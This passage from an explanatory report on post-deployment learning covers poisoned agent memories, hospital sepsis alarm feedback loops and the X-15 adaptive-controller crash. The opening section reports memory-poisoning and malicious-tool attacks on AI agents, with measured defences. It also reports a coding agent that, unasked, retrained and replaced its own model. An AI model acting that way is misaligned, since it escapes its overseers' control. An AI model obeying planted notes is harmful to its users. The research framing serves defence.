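A separate demonstration shows the danger of an agent reusing its own tools. The agent wrote a tool that removed names, phone numbers and similar details from customer records, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which someone might use to identify the patients.

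These experiments used models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the exact rates may not apply to an agent running on GPT-6 Astra. But being capable didn't guarantee that a model was protected. The invented histories misled Gemini 2.5 Pro most easily and GPT-5 least easily.

Some agents can also change the model itself. In Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a coding agent with a routine maintenance task retrained and replaced the model used by both an application and the agent's own future copies, though nobody had told it to.

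### Defences and their costs

The simplest remedy Shao and colleagues tried was a warning telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, and to decide independently. They also added a safety instruction to a workflow that had become less safe. The workflow combined several draft answers and tended to select the most detailed one, even when the extra detail was harmful.

| Measure | Before the change | After the change | After the change, with a warning |
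|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with memory: refuses harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Coding agent with memory: carries out harmful requests | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Agents with misleading histories: choose a harmful action | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Agent with a new workflow: refuses harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The warning takes almost no effort to add, but in the coding agent it restored only 12.5 of the 45 points lost. It may also make an agent less useful, since the agent would give less weight to its good notes as well as its bad ones.

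A warning worked better against malicious tools from the internet. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular programs, making 371 samples, and asked agents to adopt them. The most cautious model refused 7.3 per cent of the samples without a warning and 69 per cent when told to check for safety first. Because every sample was malicious, the test doesn't measure how many harmless programs the warned agent would have refused. For saved tools, the researchers recommend an automatic scan before storage and a review by a second model before each reuse, but they didn't test either.

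Recording the source of every note would address the risk from strangers more directly. If the note about the travel agency were labelled "from an advertisement", the software could use it in a search but not base a purchase on it. ChatGPT already shows the sources of some answers, such as a past chat or a connected email, which helps a user trace a mistake after it appears. Tracing gets harder when a background process combines many conversations into one summary, because a single sentence may then have thirty sources, one of them hostile.

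Quarantine means holding back a suspicious note until a person or a program has checked it. The number of harmless notes held back for each hostile one depends mainly on how rare hostile notes are. Suppose 1 note in 10,000 is hostile, and a filter catches 90 per cent of those but also holds back 2 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of a million notes, it would stop 90 hostile ones and about 20,000 harmless ones. An owner who reviewed them would find about one hostile note in every 220, and would probably stop reading carefully long before reading that many.

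Expiry deletes notes after a set time or when the agent hasn't used them for a while. A three-month limit would have deleted Illingworth's forgotten rule, but expiry based on disuse wouldn't have, because the tool was using the rule all the time. A three-month limit might also delete a note about a nut allergy that hadn't come up since the summer, so different kinds of note would need different limits.

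Owner review is useful because only the owner can recognise some errors. But Muse updates its pages 24 times a day, and if each update changed three lines, the owner would have more than 2,000 changed lines to read each month. Illingworth had personally written the harmful line, in a file open to inspection, and still took months to look at it.

A company could search for the same suspicious note across millions of accounts, which no single owner can do, but privacy protections may prevent this. Meta told users that it would offer an encryption option later in 2026 that would prevent even Meta from reading a Muse agent's data. Owners who chose it would have more privacy, but Meta could no longer search their files for notes planted by strangers.

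## Hospital alarms that change the outcomes they predict

Retraining a hospital alarm on accurate records can make it worse, even when the staff do everything right. If a warning leads doctors to treat a patient in time, the predicted emergency may never happen, and the records then show a warning with no emergency after it. An alarm retrained on those records may learn not to warn about similar patients.

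### From a blood test to an alert

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but early signs such as fever and a fast pulse also occur in many milder illnesses. Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to more than half of American hospitals, released an alarm called the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018 and a revised version in 2022.

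*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) lists the revised model's inputs, which include a patient's age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, medication and nurses' assessments. Every 15 minutes the software turns these into a score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 doesn't mean a 60 per cent chance of sepsis. The hospital sets a threshold, and a score above it triggers an alert.

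Suppose a patient with a cough arrives at two in the afternoon and scores 8 in a hospital where the alert threshold is 30. At five a nurse records a faster pulse, and the score rises to 19. Soon after six the laboratory reports a high white cell count, and the score rises to 34, which triggers an alert. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* lists antibiotics, fluids, closer monitoring and a review by a senior doctor as typical responses. The hospital may also silence further alerts about the same patient for some hours.

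The score changes throughout the day while the model's weights stay fixed. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) explains that most medical models are frozen in use and need periodic retraining.

### What the original model picked up

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the original model on close to 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. They measured its AUC, the chance that a patient who develops sepsis scores higher than one who doesn't. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the AUC was 63 per cent, while Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases even though it flagged nearly one patient in five. Only 12 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight of them to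 find one case.

The Michigan researchers and Epic had defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a clinical definition and removed alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

A later Michigan study of 77,000 patients measured how much this timing matters. The model's AUC was 87 per cent when the researchers counted every score from a patient's stay, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). It fell to 62 per cent when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 per cent, barely better than chance, when they used only scores from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The model had apparently been relying on the tests and treatments that doctors ordered because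 they already suspected sepsis.

COVID-19 changed the patients that the sepsis model was monitoring, but the model stayed the same. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the number of alerts before and after each health system's first case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9 per cent three weeks before that case to 21 per cent three weeks after it. Daily alerts rose by 43 per cent, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35 per cent. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

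The percentage rose partly because hospitals had cancelled routine operations, which left them with sicker patients on average. But if the only change had been the loss of 3,500 patients who never triggered alerts, the percentage would have reached only 14 per cent. The study didn't measure the alerts' accuracy, so the extra ones may have been false or may have reflected a real increase in severe illness.

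### The revised model and its rivals

Hospitals train the revised model on their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The revised model's AUC was 82 to 92 per cent, compared with 65 to 84 per cent for the original. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, about twice the original's share.

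The revised model also seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a common check for sepsis), its AUC fell by just 1 to 3 points. Those earlier scores can still reflect clues from the staff. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that suspicion can influence the data before anyone documents it. A worried nurse might take a patient's pulse more often, for example.

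Dutta and colleagues ran the revised model at Mass General Brigham for almost six months in 2024, storing its scores without showing them to clinicians. Over 198,494 visits, its AUC was 89 per cent. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, it flagged 21 per cent of patients and caught 82 per cent of the sepsis cases, typically 3.4 hours ahead. Only 11 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have faced about as many false alarms per case as in the old Michigan study but missed far fewer cases.

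These figures call for caution for two reasons. First, counting only scores from before the first lactate order gave an AUC of just 75 per cent, although cutting them off at the first culture or antibiotic order made no difference. Second, three standard definitions of sepsis gave 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases among the same patients, with AUCs from 85 to 94 per cent.

Rivals such as COMPOSER and the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) have generally had higher reported accuracy than Epic's revised model, according to Wong and colleagues. It is less clear how much any of these alarms help patients. In *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of alarms in emergency care, only three of 11 studies measured clinical outcomes.

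The best evidence comes from randomised trials, two of which appear in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review. In one trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, a warning flag and an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients also spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the control group, though the pharmacists may account for some of the improvement. In the other trial, at a Thai hospital, an alarm raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60 to 68 per cent, but the median wait fell by only four minutes.

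Larger claims about deaths come from studies with weaker designs. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that, in a study of TREWS at five hospitals, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours. The study did not assign quick responses at random, and they may have been more common on well-staffed wards. After one hospital system introduced a deep-learning alarm for nurses, sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points, according to *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*.

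Before-and-after comparisons like this one can mislead if an alarm makes staff notice milder cases. Suppose that before a hospital installs an alarm, 20 of its 100 sepsis patients die. If staff then recognise another 25 cases, all mild and none fatal, the death rate falls from 20 to 16 per cent even though no lives have been saved. Dutta and colleagues raise this problem with a study that attributed a large fall in sepsis deaths to the original Epic model. Wong and colleagues conclude that the revised model's effect on mortality still needs research.

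### When prevention looks like an error

The more effectively doctors respond to an alarm, the less accurate it can appear. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. Staff respond with fluids and a steroid, the patient's blood pressure does not fall, and the prediction turns out wrong.

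Suppose the alarm sounds whenever a patient's predicted risk is above 30 per cent. It gives 100 patients a risk of 40 per cent, which would be correct if nobody treated them. Doctors treat all 100, the treatment halves the risk, and 20 patients have the event. The predicted risk now looks twice as high as it should have been. Eighty of the alerts look false, but in 20 of those cases the treatment prevented the event. If the treatment had worked perfectly, all 100 alerts would look false.

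Retraining on these records lowers the score for similar patients to 20 per cent. That is below the threshold, so the alarm does not sound, treatment stops, and 40 of the next 100 patients have the event. Another round of retraining restores the 40 per cent score and the cycle repeats, much like the example from Perdomo and colleagues in which retraining alternates between two answers forever. With one round of retraining a year, 20 patients in every second group of 100 have an event that the hospital knew how to prevent. Combining both years' records gives 60 events in 200 patients, or 30 per cent, which is no longer above the threshold.

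In a real hospital the swings would be smaller, because doctors recognise and treat some patients without an alarm. But it can be hard to tell whether a model is getting worse or care is getting better. Davis and colleagues tracked a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. In the last year of the study, readmissions seemed to be falling relative to the model's predictions. They note that either better care or a less accurate model could explain this.

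A sepsis alarm can also inflate its own measured accuracy. Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis requires failing organs, a culture order and at least two doses of antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, that patient may count as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the revised model's accuracy. They find it somewhat reassuring that sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels after the revised model was introduced. But all four health systems had previously used the original model's alerts, so the comparison may not show what the rates would be without any alarm.

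### When denial of treatment confirms the score

A low predicted chance of survival can lead doctors to withhold treatment that might have proved the prediction wrong. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. Because ECMO is scarce and can cause serious complications, a hospital does not offer it to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 per cent.

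The model predicts a 9 per cent chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Under the rule, doctors don't offer ECMO, and the patient dies. Other transplant patients also die without being offered ECMO. When the hospital retrains the model five years later, it predicts a survival rate of 0 per cent for such patients.

Here retraining doesn't reverse the prediction. The prediction of 0 per cent survival keeps these patients off ECMO, their deaths match it, and the next round of retraining changes nothing. In the terms of Perdomo and colleagues, this is a stable point, and a terrible one. If better ECMO machines could by then save 25 of every 100 such patients, the hospital couldn't learn this from its records, because none of them would have received ECMO. The police forecasts had the same gap in their data for districts that no patrol visited.

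The harm doesn't depend on retraining and begins with the first patient who misses a useful treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single deployment can harm patients while the model's AUC stays the same or even rises. In the paper's example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all patients near the end of life but wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model to predict who will live six months, and stops treating those with a poor outlook. These patients have fast-growing tumours, which respond best to radiotherapy.

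Suppose there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. When all of them receive radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive six months. The model predicts exactly these rates, and its AUC is 60 per cent. The centre then stops treating the fast group, and only 20 of them survive. Under the new policy, 20 more people die within six months, but the AUC rises to 71 per cent because the model ranks patients by group and the survival gap between the groups has widened.

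A rise in AUC can also be good news. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change means when everybody, or nobody, received the treatment before the model arrived:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
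| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

An alarm that introduces a new treatment for high-risk patients belongs in the last row of the table, where falling accuracy is a sign of success. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this may help explain the original Epic model's poor result at Michigan. They may be right, but we can't tell from the table, because doctors at Michigan were already treating some patients for sepsis and not others. The proof also assumes that the model divides patients by a single yes-or-no trait and that the mix of patients stays the same.

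Calibration, the other common measure, compares predicted risks with actual rates. In a calibrated model, for example, 40 per cent of patients with a predicted risk of 40 per cent have the event. Checking calibration at the cancer centre would show that something had changed, since the model predicts 40 per cent survival in the fast group and only 20 per cent survive. But it would show the same kind of gap for the successful blood pressure alarm, which predicts 40 events where 20 occur. A team that treats every such gap as an error would retrain both models, and the cancer centre's new prediction of 20 per cent survival would make radiotherapy look even more futile.

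Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, under the same assumptions, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment was useless for treatment decisions, because it either changed nobody's treatment or changed treatment only where that made no difference to the outcome. A hospital that requires calibration to stay unchanged is therefore requiring a model that doesn't affect its patients' outcomes.

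### Retraining on 130,000 admissions

In 2023 Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated such loops in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, using records of 130,000 intensive care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days. The researchers varied how often clinicians followed the predictions and how well the treatment worked, and changed the outcomes to match.

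The researchers adjusted each model to flag 90 per cent of the patients who had the outcome, and measured its specificity, the share of other patients it did not flag. In the first scenario, a hospital used a model that predicted death and retrained it once on the resulting records. The model lost 9 to 39 per cent of its specificity. If 100 of 1,000 patients die and specificity starts at 80 per cent, the model raises 180 false alarms among the 900 survivors. If specificity falls by a quarter, to 60 per cent, the number of false alarms doubles to 360.

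A likely reason is that patients whom the treatment saved enter the new data as survivors, although they looked as ill as earlier patients who died. The retrained model therefore separates the two groups less well, and to keep flagging 90 per cent of the patients who die, it has to flag more who will live.

One model can also spoil the data for another. In the second scenario, the hospital first used a model to predict kidney injury, then built one to predict death. Preventing kidney injury also prevented some deaths, which lowered the second model's specificity by 8 to 15 per cent. In the third, both models ran at once, and each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 per cent. When doctors act on one prediction, the patient's condition changes and the other prediction becomes out of date. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* notes that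 predictions would need freshly gathered data, which may be too expensive or impractical to collect.

Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case. Their wide ranges reflect a practical difficulty, since a hospital seldom knows in advance how often its staff will follow a model or how much the treatment will help. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* reports their advice to simulate a model's updates separately at each hospital that plans to use it.

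The results are simulated, but hospitals may already be training models on records that an earlier model influenced. The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied used the original Epic model's alerts before training the revised model on their own past patients. If those records come from years when the original was in use, they include patients whose treatment or diagnosis it influenced. The revised model still outperformed the original at all four systems, so any damage from training on such records was smaller than the gains from the new design.

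### Finding out what would have happened otherwise

The hospital can't tell from its records how many of the patients flagged by the alarm would have had the event without a warning. The most direct way to find out is a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns whole wards, hospitals or groups of staff to work with or without the model. Balcarcel and colleagues and van Amsterdam and colleagues both recommend this. In the blood pressure example, wards with the alarm would have 20 events per 100 high-risk patients and the others would have 40, so the trial would detect the benefit even though the alarm looked inaccurate. A trial would also detect the harm at the cancer centre, where the model looked accurate.

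Measuring patient outcomes also shows whether warnings come early enough. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models* (2020) describes a simulated trial of several alert models in which treatment can come too late. Accuracy figures didn't show how many bad outcomes each model would prevent, since an alarm may be right every time even if it sounds only when the patient can no longer be saved.

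Trials are expensive and can take years. By the time one ends, the hospital may have retrained the model or begun to treat different patients. A hospital that retrains its model each year could not practically run a full trial of every update, so it would have to rely partly on evidence about earlier versions.

A less drastic option is to keep a small permanent comparison group by randomly withholding some alerts. If the software suppressed 10 of the 100 alerts in the blood pressure example, two more patients would be expected to have the event. Doctors could still treat anyone they recognised as ill, but a family might reasonably object that the hospital had calculated a warning and hidden it. Withholding alerts becomes much harder to defend once a trial has shown that the alarm helps, but it can be difficult even before then. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both Epic models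 silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

Mass General Brigham avoided most of this difficulty by running its silent test before deciding whether to introduce the alerts, so no patient lost a warning that the hospital would otherwise have given. The test shows how accurate the model was when its predictions did not influence care, but that record becomes less useful as patients and treatments change.

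Another approach is to judge the model only on patients whom doctors didn't treat. This avoids withholding any alerts, but doctors don't choose whom to treat at random. Suppose the model gives each of 100 patients a 40 per cent risk, and doctors treat the 50 who look worst. Suppose also that, without treatment, the risk would be 55 per cent for those 50 and 25 per cent for the others. Tested only on the untreated patients, the model would appear to overestimate risk, although its predictions are right on average across all 100.

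*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) discusses this bias and a standard correction, the same inverse weighting that can correct police records. If doctors leave one in ten patients of a certain kind untreated, each untreated patient counts ten times. If they leave one in 1,000 untreated, each counts 1,000 times, so a single patient can dominate the result. If staff always act on the alarm, there are no untreated patients to weight.

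Prediction under intervention estimates a patient's risk under each stated treatment, such as 40 per cent with ordinary care and 20 per cent with early fluids, instead of a single risk. TREWS partly does this already, since it estimates the chance of septic shock if a patient receives only standard care. In the blood pressure example, retraining on treated patients would confirm the 20 per cent estimate and leave the 40 per cent estimate unchanged, so the alarm would keep sounding. At the cancer centre, the method could identify the patients who gain most from radiotherapy, who aren't necessarily those likely to live longest.

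The estimates are only as good as the data on who received each treatment and why. If doctors give fluids to patients who look grey, but nobody records their colour, the treated patients will do worse than the model expects and the fluids will seem less useful than they are. Balcarcel and colleagues consider trial data ideal for this reason. Without trials, the method depends on the records containing everything important that influenced the doctors' choices.

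All of these methods work better if the hospital knows which patients the model affected. Vaid and colleagues conclude that hospitals may have to record the use of their models. A useful log would include the model version, the score, the time, whether anyone saw the alert, and what staff did next. In the blood pressure example, it would have shown the team that doctors had treated all 100 patients, so the 20 events didn't measure the untreated risk. A log alone can't reveal that risk, but it costs far less than a trial.

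The hospital may not be free to act on what it finds. Davis and colleagues note that licences can forbid hitherto purchased models from being adjusted or retrained by hospitals, so a hospital can only switch the model off or wait for the vendor. Hospitals have more control over Epic's revised model because they train it on their own patients, but they also have to work out which of those patients an earlier alarm affected.

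## The X-15 crash of 1967 and the rule against learning in flight

Hospitals retrain their alarms months or years apart, but the flight controller on the X-15, an experimental rocket plane of the 1960s, adjusted itself continuously during flights of about 12 minutes. On 15 November 1967 the plane broke up in the air, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), this was the only accident as of 2014 to have killed crew on an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

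An adaptive controller changes its own settings while in use. The X-15's changed only three main numbers, one each for pitch (the nose moving up or down), roll (the wings tilting) and yaw (the nose turning left or right). It was far simpler than a neural network, but flight data changed how it behaved, and nobody could check a change before it took effect.

### What gain is, and why one value wouldn't do

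NASA and the US Air Force flew three X-15s a total of 199 times between 1959 and 1968. A B-52 bomber dropped the plane at a height of about 14 kilometres. The pilot then climbed under rocket power, sometimes above 100 kilometres, and glided back to land.

The controller corrected errors in the plane's rotation. If the pilot used the stick to command the nose to rise at 2 degrees per second and it was rising at only 1, the controller moved the tail surfaces to make up the difference. Feedback gain is how strongly a controller corrects an error. With a gain of 0.5, the controller moves the tail by half a degree for an error of 1 degree per second.

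The right gain depends on how hard the air pushes on the tail. Suppose that, high up, each correction removes half the error, so an error of 1 shrinks to 0.5 and then 0.25. If the air then pushes five times as hard and the gain stays the same, each correction removes two and a half times the error. The error goes from 1 to −1.5, then 2.25, then −3.4, so the plane swings more widely each time. In online learning, a step size that is too large can cause the same kind of overshoot.

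During X-15 flights, the pressure of the airflow ranged from almost nothing to about nine tonnes per square metre. Two X-15s used fixed gains, which the pilot could select. Engineers can also set the gain from measurements of speed and air pressure, but that requires reliable measurements and good knowledge of the plane's aerodynamics. The third X-15 carried Honeywell's MH-96 controller, which needed neither.

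### How the MH-96 adjusted itself

The MH-96 raised its gain until the control signals began to oscillate slightly, a sign that the plane was close to instability. If the oscillation grew too large, it lowered the gain. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, a conference paper from 2008, express the rule as

y = |F(δ)| − k

Here δ is the controller's output, F is a filter that passes only oscillations near a chosen frequency, and k is the largest acceptable oscillation. The gain falls when y is positive and rises when y is negative.

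This worked well for years. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) records only two lasting faults in 65 flights that affected the system's performance. One pilot judged that, outside the atmosphere and during reentry, the plane was "vastly superior" to those with fixed gains. On a simulator, the MH-96 could fly versions of the X-15 that were uncontrollable without help.

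It also had known weaknesses. Its gain was above or below the intended value most of the time, though this usually made little difference. Electrical noise or abrupt movements of the stick could push the gain too low. On two flights it stayed much too high, and the pilot briefly lost control of roll.

### Five minutes in November

The accident flight was Adams's seventh in an X-15. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct it second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, and NASA's *Michael J. Adams* gives most of the heights and speeds.

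The B-52 released the plane at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 27 kilometres, electricity began to arc in the motor of an experiment in the right wingtip. According to NASA (2015), the motor was a commercial product containing a high-voltage part that the plane's designers didn't know about. The experiment had flown before without trouble, but only at lower altitudes, where the denser air had prevented arcing. The arcing disturbed the plane's electrical system for nearly three minutes.

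Warning lights showed Adams that the computer supplying his flight instruments had a fault. He continued with the planned experiments, one of which required him to rock the wings so that a camera could scan the horizon. The wings rocked two or three times as far as they should have, and the nose began to drift to the right. At the top of the climb, 81 kilometres up, it was 15 degrees off heading.

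The drift paused and then resumed. Adams had meanwhile taken manual control of the small rockets that turned the plane where the air was too thin for the tail to work. Within half a minute the plane was descending with its nose at right angles to its flight path. Mission control had no display of its heading, and at 10:33:25 the controller told Adams he was in "real good shape".

At about 70 kilometres the plane met thicker air and went into a spin at five times the speed of sound. Adams reported the spin at 10:34:01. The X-15 had no recommended procedure for recovering from a spin, but after three turns the plane came out of it at 36 kilometres, through some combination of Adams's technique and the plane's natural stability. It was upside down and diving steeply, but still high enough to roll upright and pull out.

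Seven seconds later the MH-96 began driving the tail surfaces back and forth to their limits. The plane pitched up and down more and more violently until the loads exceeded 15 times the force of gravity. It started to break up at 10:34:54, at an altitude of about 20 kilometres, less than five minutes after launch. NASA's biography of Adams puts the break-up at 10 minutes and 35 seconds after launch, but at the speed of that dive the plane would have hit the ground long before then.

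### Why the gain stayed too high

In the thin air at the top of a flight, the tail had almost no effect, so the MH-96 normally raised its gain to the maximum. As the plane fell from 36 to 20 kilometres, the air became more than ten times denser, and the gain needed to drop quickly.

NASA's 1971 report describes two ways the gain could fail to drop. One was slack in the mechanical linkages. The slack could absorb a small oscillation in the signals before it moved the tail, so the oscillation that should have lowered the gain didn't build up until something jolted the plane.

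The other was saturation, in which part of a system reaches its maximum output. If a large, slow command already holds a circuit at its maximum, a small oscillation on top of it doesn't show in the output. When this happened, the gain changer detected no oscillation and raised the gain further. NASA found that this had happened on the two earlier flights on which pilots lost control of roll.

After the spin, the pitching oscillation grew until the tail surfaces were moving as fast as they could, at 26 degrees per second. When surfaces lag behind their commands, their late corrections can add to the swing they were meant to stop. The tail surfaces also controlled roll, so the pitching used up the movement Adams needed to turn the plane upright.

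### How much was the controller's fault?

The accident board concluded that Adams had let the plane drift off heading because of distraction, misread instruments and possibly vertigo, and that the MH-96 controller had then caused the break-up. Its two major recommendations were a heading display in the control room and medical tests to screen pilots for vertigo. Neither concerned the controller, although the crash had destroyed the only X-15 that carried one.

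Barshi and colleagues blamed Adams less. They found no evidence that disorientation affected his flying during the climb or the experiments. The board had considered the cockpit instruments accurate, but the main attitude display had two modes and, as NASA notes, didn't show which was in use. Adams had switched it to the less common mode for a precision task. He later seems to have read it as if it were in the usual mode, which may be why he didn't correct the drift.

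His workload was also extremely high by then, as he was trying to hold a precise attitude for an experiment while several systems failed. He was supposed to switch off the MH-96 when he took manual control, but he apparently forgot. Barshi and colleagues think switching it off would probably have prevented the final oscillation.

The data mission control received from the plane became erratic one minute into the flight, and one engineer reported that Adams was having control problems. Barshi and colleagues conclude that mission control could very likely have saved the plane by calling off the experiments at that point. They trace the underlying cause to managers who didn't require tests of experimental equipment at the temperatures and pressures it would meet in flight.

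On this evidence, the MH-96 removed Adams's last chance of surviving the emergency, though it didn't start it. A lower fixed gain might have let him pull out of the dive, but it's impossible to be sure, because a fixed-gain X-15 was also harder to handle during reentry.

### What a newer design did in simulation

Dydek and colleagues simulated the MH-96 and the X-15 to find out whether modern adaptive control would have done better. They modelled the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, so that moving it the full 30 degrees had the effect of moving it only 6. The simulated plane drifted about 15 degrees off heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spin, while the gains oscillated.

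They then replaced the MH-96 with a new controller. It started with gains calculated in advance for ten points along the flight and added corrections, which it adjusted in flight to make the plane respond like a model of an undamaged X-15.

The design had two safeguards that the MH-96 lacked. It didn't adapt to errors caused only by a tail surface reaching its limit, and it pulled the adjusted numbers back if they grew past a set bound. Dydek and colleagues also had a mathematical proof that the controller would remain stable under stated assumptions. With the same fault, the new controller completed the flight about as accurately as it did with no fault.

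They conclude that with a controller of this kind, all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely. The simulation doesn't support such a broad claim. The 80 per cent loss was an assumption, chosen without recorded data from the accident flight, and the new controller was designed for this type of fault. A program replaced Adams and steered towards the planned speed and altitude, so no one could misread a display. The simulation also didn't reproduce the excessive wing rocking or the recovery from the spin. The missing recovery matters most, because the real oscillation began after it, and nobody tested the new controller in that dive.

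The comparison also does not show that adaptation made the difference, because the new controller measured more of the plane's motion and had better basic gains. To separate these effects, the researchers would have had to test those gains without the adaptive part. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky returned to the accident with a similar design in a later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010).

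NASA kept working on adaptive control. It developed a controller for its Space Launch System, a large rocket, with fixed gains and a simple adaptive part. The adaptive part strengthens the response when the rocket strays too far from its intended orientation and weakens it when it detects unwanted oscillation. In 2013 NASA tested the software on an F/A-18 jet over more than 100 simulated rocket trajectories.

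### Learned and learning systems

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American civil aircraft, distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI. A learned system is frozen before it enters service, while a learning system keeps changing as it operates. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first issued in 2024, gives the example of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance standard whose developers used machine learning to produce its risk models.

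The FAA accepts periodic retraining of a learned system if each new version goes through safety assurance before release. It regards learning in operation as a research topic, because no one can qualify each version of a system that keeps changing. The maker would instead have to show that the learning process itself is safe, which the FAA suggests may require new regulations, perhaps with active monitoring or repeated certification.

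On passenger aircraft, this has much the same effect as an outright ban, because the maker has no established way to prove that a learning system is safe.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules for AI in aviation. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency had not yet responded to the comments. EASA plans a second proposal that would apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation.

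In a September summary for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) said it expects evidence that a system works safely within declared operating conditions, control over its configuration, and monitoring for drift after deployment. The summary doesn't address learning in operation, but these expectations would be hard to meet with a system that changed its own weights in flight, because its configuration would no longer be the one EASA had examined.

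In June EASA also released a draft of its latest guidance, which for the first time covers reinforcement learning and operations with no human user present (EASA, 2026). The guidance could cover reinforcement learning without allowing aircraft to learn in flight, since a developer can train a controller by trial and error in a simulator, then freeze it before certification.

### What the restriction buys and what it costs

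Freezing gives the regulator a fixed version to certify and lets investigators rerun that version after an accident. It also keeps a fleet uniform. If 500 aircraft each learned from their own flights, there would soon be 500 versions, and a pilot might fly a different one every day. The X-15 programme had this problem on a smaller scale. Its three planes ended up with different instrument panels and slightly different emergency procedures, which NASA says caused confusion when things went wrong.

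The case for freezing is stronger for a neural network than for a system like the MH-96. If engineers tested ten values for each of the MH-96's three gains, they would have to simulate 1,000 combinations. The same test on a small network with 1,000 weights would require 10^1,000 combinations. Regulators might therefore be able to approve a narrow range of adjustment long before they could approve unrestricted learning.

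One drawback of freezing a controller is that it can't learn to handle damage its designers didn't foresee, which is when adaptation would be most valuable. Assessing each new version also delays fixes. If assessment takes three months, an airline that discovers a fault in January must keep flying with the faulty system, restrict its use or switch it off until April. The FAA acknowledges that safety assurance limits how often makers can update their systems, and wants the amount of checking to be proportionate to the change.

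Freezing the software also doesn't protect against untested changes elsewhere in the aircraft, such as the motor in the X-15's wingtip. The FAA recommends gaining experience with AI on experimental aircraft and small drones, where society accepts more risk. The X-15 was experimental too, but after several years of flights its engineers had come to treat it as operational and added new equipment without working out how it might affect the electronics.

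## Robots and vehicles that improve from their own work

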